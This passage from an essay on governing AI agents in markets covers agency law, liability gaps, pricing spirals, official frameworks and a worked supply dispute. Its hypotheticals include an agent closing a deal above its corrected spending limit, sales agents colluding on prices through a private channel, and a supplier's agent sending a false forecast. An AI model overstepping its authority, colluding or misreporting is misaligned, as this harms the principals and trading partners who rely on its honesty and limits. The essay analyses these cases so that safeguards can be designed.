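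A known principal may also dispute what its agent had permission to do. *Risks and Controls* gives the example of a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company can't undo the purchase on its own and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

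Hobbes's rule binds the author only to agreements the actor had authority to make, which would seem to favour the buyer. But the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, often protects the seller. Under its doctrine of apparent authority, a principal that gives others good reason to think its agent has permission may have to honour the deal. That makes sense here because the seller could not see the buyer's internal limit. If buyers could escape any purchase by pointing to a setting in their own software, no seller could rely on their agents' promises. The buyer could have avoided the problem by having its agent recheck its authority just before committing.

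Srinivasan points out that scholars who apply agency law to AI usually imagine one principal directing one agent. The manufacturer's agent might instead ask a purchasing service to find parts, and the service's agent might create three more agents to bargain with suppliers. Each step needs a record of who delegated what to whom, so that the final promise can be traced back to the manufacturer.

### Making the agent a legal person

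Some legal scholars want the law to recognise the agent as well as its principal. *How to Count AIs* (2026) distinguishes thin identity, which connects an AI's actions to human principals, from thick identity, which identifies the agent itself. It argues that thin identity is not enough, partly because people can give AI agents incentives, and an incentive works only if it reaches the agent whose conduct it is meant to change. It therefore proposes a new kind of legal entity, the A-corp.

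Such an entity would partly meet Harari's objection if it owned assets that a court could seize. But the manufacturer might be worse off dealing with it. A supplier could put its agent in a separate entity holding £500, let it take a £5,000 order, and leave the manufacturer with only £500 to claim against. To prevent this, the law would have to require a deposit or insurance, or let claimants pursue the firm behind the entity.

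A law article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years the law has recognised legal persons that are not human, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but these have always acted through human officeholders whom the authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act without any such officeholder. On this argument, the manufacturer needs somebody within reach of the law, and giving the agent legal status does not provide that. The supplier is already a legal person with human officers, so making its agent a legal person too would add little.

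### Harm that no single agent caused

Both approaches assume that an investigator can trace the harm to a particular agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. Agents built on similar models may fail in the same way at the same time. Agents may also reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them, or pursue goals that are individually reasonable but produce a bad result together. This can happen even when one organisation controls every agent.

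Suppose news of the supplier's shortfall reaches ten manufacturers whose agents run on the same model. Each agent sensibly orders 400 spare parts from the only other seller, which has 2,000 in stock. The orders total 4,000 parts, so at least half of that demand goes unmet. Each order has an accountable principal, but none of the ten principals did anything wrong.

The philosopher Christian List has long argued that a group can itself be an agent. In an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, he says that the group must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to act on its environment to pursue them. A suitably organised company meets these conditions, but a crowd moving through a square does not, even though it may show patterns that none of its members intended.

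List's interest in group agents comes partly from what he calls responsibility gaps. A company may cause harm that nobody can trace to an employee, manager or director. The law fills the gap by holding the company itself liable and making it pay compensation. List asks whether we should treat harm that an AI system causes, and that nobody can trace to a person, like harm from an avalanche, for which no one is to blame, or find a similar way to fill the gap.

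The ten purchasing agents are more like a crowd than a company, because they have no common goal and no shared picture of the market. The agents of the supplier, the carrier and the manufacturer share a record of the order but have different goals. The team that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem comes closer to meeting List's conditions, since it had a goal, a database that represented its progress, and tools for acting. But Anthropic owned the whole team, so there was already a company to answer for it. List's conditions therefore seem easiest to meet when all the agents have one owner, which is also when the law least needs a new party to hold liable.

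A lasting cartel is a harder case. If several firms' sales agents use a private channel to agree on minimum prices and monitor one another, they may well meet all three conditions. A court could then describe the cartel as an agent, but it would still have to collect any fine from the firms because the cartel has no money of its own.

List (2021) proposes that regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or someone has arranged to take on the liability, or both. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that the first requirement is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking an AI system's quality. He also argues that an arrangement to transfer liability can fill a gap only by relying on principles of group responsibility that we can justify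 independently of AI.

A parts market could make such an arrangement by having every member pay into a compensation fund. That would help a manufacturer hurt by a rush of orders, even though no firm was at fault. Da Silva's point still applies, because the members would need a reason to pay for one another's bad luck. They might accept that, since they all profit from trading at machine speed, they should share the losses it causes.

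### Terms that nobody chose

Compensation does not give the members of a market any control over the terms on which they trade. When thousands of agents bargain, they settle into usual prices, customary conditions and a common view of which offers to take seriously. Baronchelli argues that Hobbes's account fails for the market as a whole, because people authorise each bargain but not the terms that come to prevail.

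Prices can behave this way without any agreement. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers used pricing programs that tracked each other, and the price of a textbook about flies rose above $23 million. A similar spiral could start in the parts market. Suppose one supplier's agent always charges 1% less than its rival, and the rival's agent always charges 25% more than the first. Each rule is harmless alone, but together they multiply the rival's price by 0.99 × 1.25 = 1.2375 in every round, so a £5 part costs about £42 after ten rounds.

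People may also fail to notice that their agents are getting them worse deals. Baronchelli describes Anthropic's Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded items on behalf of 69 of the company's employees for a week in December 2025. In some runs, each person was randomly assigned a stronger or a weaker model. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one. Yet people with weaker agents rated the fairness of their deals almost the same as people with stronger agents did. They did not know what a better agent could have got for them. A small supplier with a cheap agent could be in the same position, and would have no breach to complain about.

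Baronchelli thinks a few platforms that each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them, are a more likely outcome than the single sovereign Hobbes proposed as a remedy for disorder. He prefers the arrangement in existing markets, where different institutions hold different powers. He judges an arrangement by whether a person harmed by the combined effect of many agents can reach someone with the authority to remedy the harm.

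In the parts market, the operator might run the software and keep the log, while an independent arbitrator hears disputes. A competition authority could examine prices, and a court could enforce awards and review the operator's conduct. The operator would not have to judge complaints about its own rules. But dividing powers this way can leave no institution responsible for a problem. If two suppliers' prices rise together without any messages between their agents, the operator may find no broken rule and the competition authority may find no agreement. Somebody needs a duty to act on such cases, because otherwise each institution can refer the complaint to another.

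Courts and regulators are also slow. *Risks and Controls* recommends that markets delay some transactions and pause trading automatically when agents' actions become dangerously synchronised, as stock exchanges do. An automatic pause could stop the price spiral after two or three rounds and give the people in charge time to decide what to do.

### Markets built for agents

A market can have such safeguards from the start only if somebody plans it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Baronchelli discusses, calls the layer of digital markets in which agents trade a "sandbox economy". It classifies these economies by whether they arise by accident or design, and by how easily their effects spread into the human economy. The paper warns that we are heading for one that arises by accident and whose effects spread freely.

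A deliberately designed, bounded market for parts could admit only firms with a verified identity and a deposit, limit each agent's daily spending, and release payments after a cooling-off period. Some companies already set boundaries of this kind. According to a case study published by Singapore's technology regulator, the drug company MSD restricts agents built into suppliers' software to that software by default, because nobody has exhaustively tested what they might do across several systems.

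Boundaries work best when the goods and the harm both stay inside them. An operator can reverse a trade in computing time within a sandbox, but it can't give the manufacturer back a lost day of production. Equal rules also don't make the agents equal. *Risks and Controls* reports other researchers' warning that agents that bargain better could earn more money, buy more computing power, and then bargain even better. A designer could give every agent the same budget, but Project Deal suggests that the stronger agents would still get better prices.

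### What official frameworks provide

Governments have started to publish rules and guidance for agents, most of it written for the organisation that deploys them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's regulator IMDA, recommends that each agent have a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically. The identity should be tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. If it is tied to another agent, the organisation has to continue the chain until it reaches a person. Permissions should be narrow and normally not transferable, and users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. IMDA admits that current identity systems work poorly when an agent acts for several people or creates other agents.

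IMDA recommends that contracts with outside companies divide the obligations between the parties. It also wants deployers to demand information and security features from outside providers, and to give their agents a smaller role if the answers are poor. That advice suits a firm buying an agent from a vendor. It is less useful to the manufacturer, which has to deal with the supplier's agent without buying it.

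Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published rules for government agencies on 4 June 2026 (DTA 2026). Its *Agentic AI addendum* states that a human should be accountable for the decisions agents make, and suggests extending this to the outcomes of complex multi-agent systems. It also requires agencies to set up secure and reliable data exchange between agents, and suggests using authentication, encryption and audit logs. Although an agency can appoint someone to answer for its own system, no agency or firm can give that person authority over the systems everyone else owns.

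*Risks and Controls*, an analysis commissioned by Australia's industry department, gives this problem more attention but creates no duties. It sorts deployments by the least governance shared by any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept a shared agreement and use shared infrastructure, much as airlines can fly between countries that follow the same international rules. In open environments, agents meet without any such agreement. A company can misjudge which category it is in, for example by treating its customer service as a closed system when customers have begun to send their own agents.

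In a federated market like the parts market, each firm's logs end at its own boundary, and investigators may be unable to join them up. *Risks and Controls* recommends identities that any participant can check, a shared log that reveals tampering, and records that each firm signs for its own agents' actions. A supplier that signs a record vouches for it, but the record may still be false.

In open environments, the technical standards for agent identity are mature, but no widely trusted body yet issues the credentials. Secure websites once had a similar problem, which Let's Encrypt, a free, automated issuer, largely solved. Withdrawing an agent's credential is also difficult, because nobody can reliably notify everyone who might rely on it.

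The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. Srinivasan cites analysis that this division leaves gaps when an agent behaves in ways its original design did not provide for. A dispute between the manufacturer and the supplier adds another difficulty, because both firms are deployers.

Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, examines five frameworks, including Singapore's, the EU AI Act and the AI Agent Standards Initiative of NIST, the US standards agency. Ruan compares them with the sociologist Talcott Parsons's account of what every society must do: secure resources, pursue collective goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Ruan concludes that the frameworks supply necessary parts, but that even an ecosystem that adopted all five would have no means of coordinating them. This conclusion depends heavily on Parsons's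 scheme, which assumes that social systems tend towards integration, and Ruan concedes that hostile agents would try to get around institutions instead of fitting into them. Whether or not one accepts the scheme, rules written for separate organisations leave relations between those organisations largely to contract.

The table compares the main ideas from research on multi-agent systems with their nearest official counterparts. Of these, only AB 316 is legislation.

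| Classical concept | Matching rule or tool | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | IMDA recommends a verifiable identity for each agent, tied to whoever supervises it | An issuer of identities that firms everywhere trust |
| Social commitment | *Risks and Controls* recommends signed records, and an acknowledgement of the terms before each deal | Proof that the recorded events happened |
| Social convention | *Risks and Controls* recommends that firms in a shared market report incidents to one another | A general duty to warn a trading partner of an ordinary shortfall |
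| Joint commitment | The DTA suggests making a human accountable for a multi-agent system's outcomes | A person with authority over several firms' agents |
| Regimentation | IMDA prefers access controls to instructions in a prompt | Control over agents that belong to other firms |
| Electronic institution | *Risks and Controls* recommends fixed message formats and cooling-off periods | A rule about who may operate the market and who oversees the operator |
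| Equilibrium | *Risks and Controls* recommends testing different firms' agents together and monitoring prices | Established places to run such tests, and a reason for colluding firms to take part |
| Sanction | California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy | A way to proceed when nobody can identify the agent's developer or principal |

### The parts order in dispute

Suppose the market requires suppliers to report a forecast by noon each day. At 10 am on Wednesday, the factory's forecast falls to 600 parts. At noon the supplier's agent reports 1,000, and on Friday 600 arrive. On Monday the manufacturer buys the other 400 elsewhere for £7 each instead of £5, which costs an extra £800. It also loses a day's production, worth £8,000.

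With an honest forecast, the manufacturer could have bought the 400 parts elsewhere on Wednesday and kept the assembly line running, so the false report caused the £8,000 cost. The manufacturer would have had to pay the £800 anyway because of the shortfall.

| Claim | Who owes whom | Record | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of £2,000 for 400 parts | The market's account owes the manufacturer | The manufacturer's receipt for 600 parts | The market's software |
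| Extra cost of £800 | The supplier owes the manufacturer | The order, the receipt and the other seller's invoice | The arbitrator named in the market's agreement |
| Lost production of £8,000 | The supplier owes the manufacturer | The noon message and the factory's own records | The arbitrator, then a court if the supplier refuses to pay |
| A share of the supplier's losses | The agent's vendor may owe the supplier | Their contract and the agent's logs | Whichever body that contract names |

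The carrier owes nothing, because it delivered everything the supplier loaded. The vendor's share is for the supplier and the vendor to settle, and the manufacturer should not have to wait until they do.

The supplier might reply that the manufacturer's agent "accepted" 600 parts on Friday and so gave up any further claim. *Risks and Controls* warns that agents from different organisations can attach different meanings to the same word, even in a fixed message format. Here "accepted" could mean that the parts arrived or that the agent took them as settling the whole order. The market's agreement should define the term and specify whether an agent that can sign for goods also has the authority to give up a claim for £8,800.

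The larger claim depends on when the supplier knew about the shortfall. If the forecast had fallen at 1 pm, the noon report would have been true, and the supplier would have had until noon on Thursday to correct it. Only the factory's records can show when the forecast fell, and the supplier controls them. So the agreement could require suppliers to keep timestamped records and let the arbitrator rule against a firm that fails to produce them.

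The arbitrator would also need to know how much a supplier can owe. A market might limit liability to the price of the order to avoid deterring small firms. With a limit of £5,000, the manufacturer would bear £3,800 of its £8,800 loss. The limit would also make a false forecast less risky for the supplier. A market could therefore keep the limit for honest failures and remove it for false reports. It could also require the supplier to send forecasts straight from the factory's system so that its agent can't change them.

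All of this depends on an agreement the firms made before anything went wrong. If the manufacturer's agent had found the supplier's agent in a public registry and paid it £5,000 directly, no market would hold the money, keep the log or name an arbitrator. The claim would rise to £10,800, because nobody would have refunded the £2,000. The manufacturer could take it to an ordinary court, but only if it could find out which firm owned the agent and where that firm was. An agent that trades outside a market should therefore find out both before it pays, or pay only on delivery.
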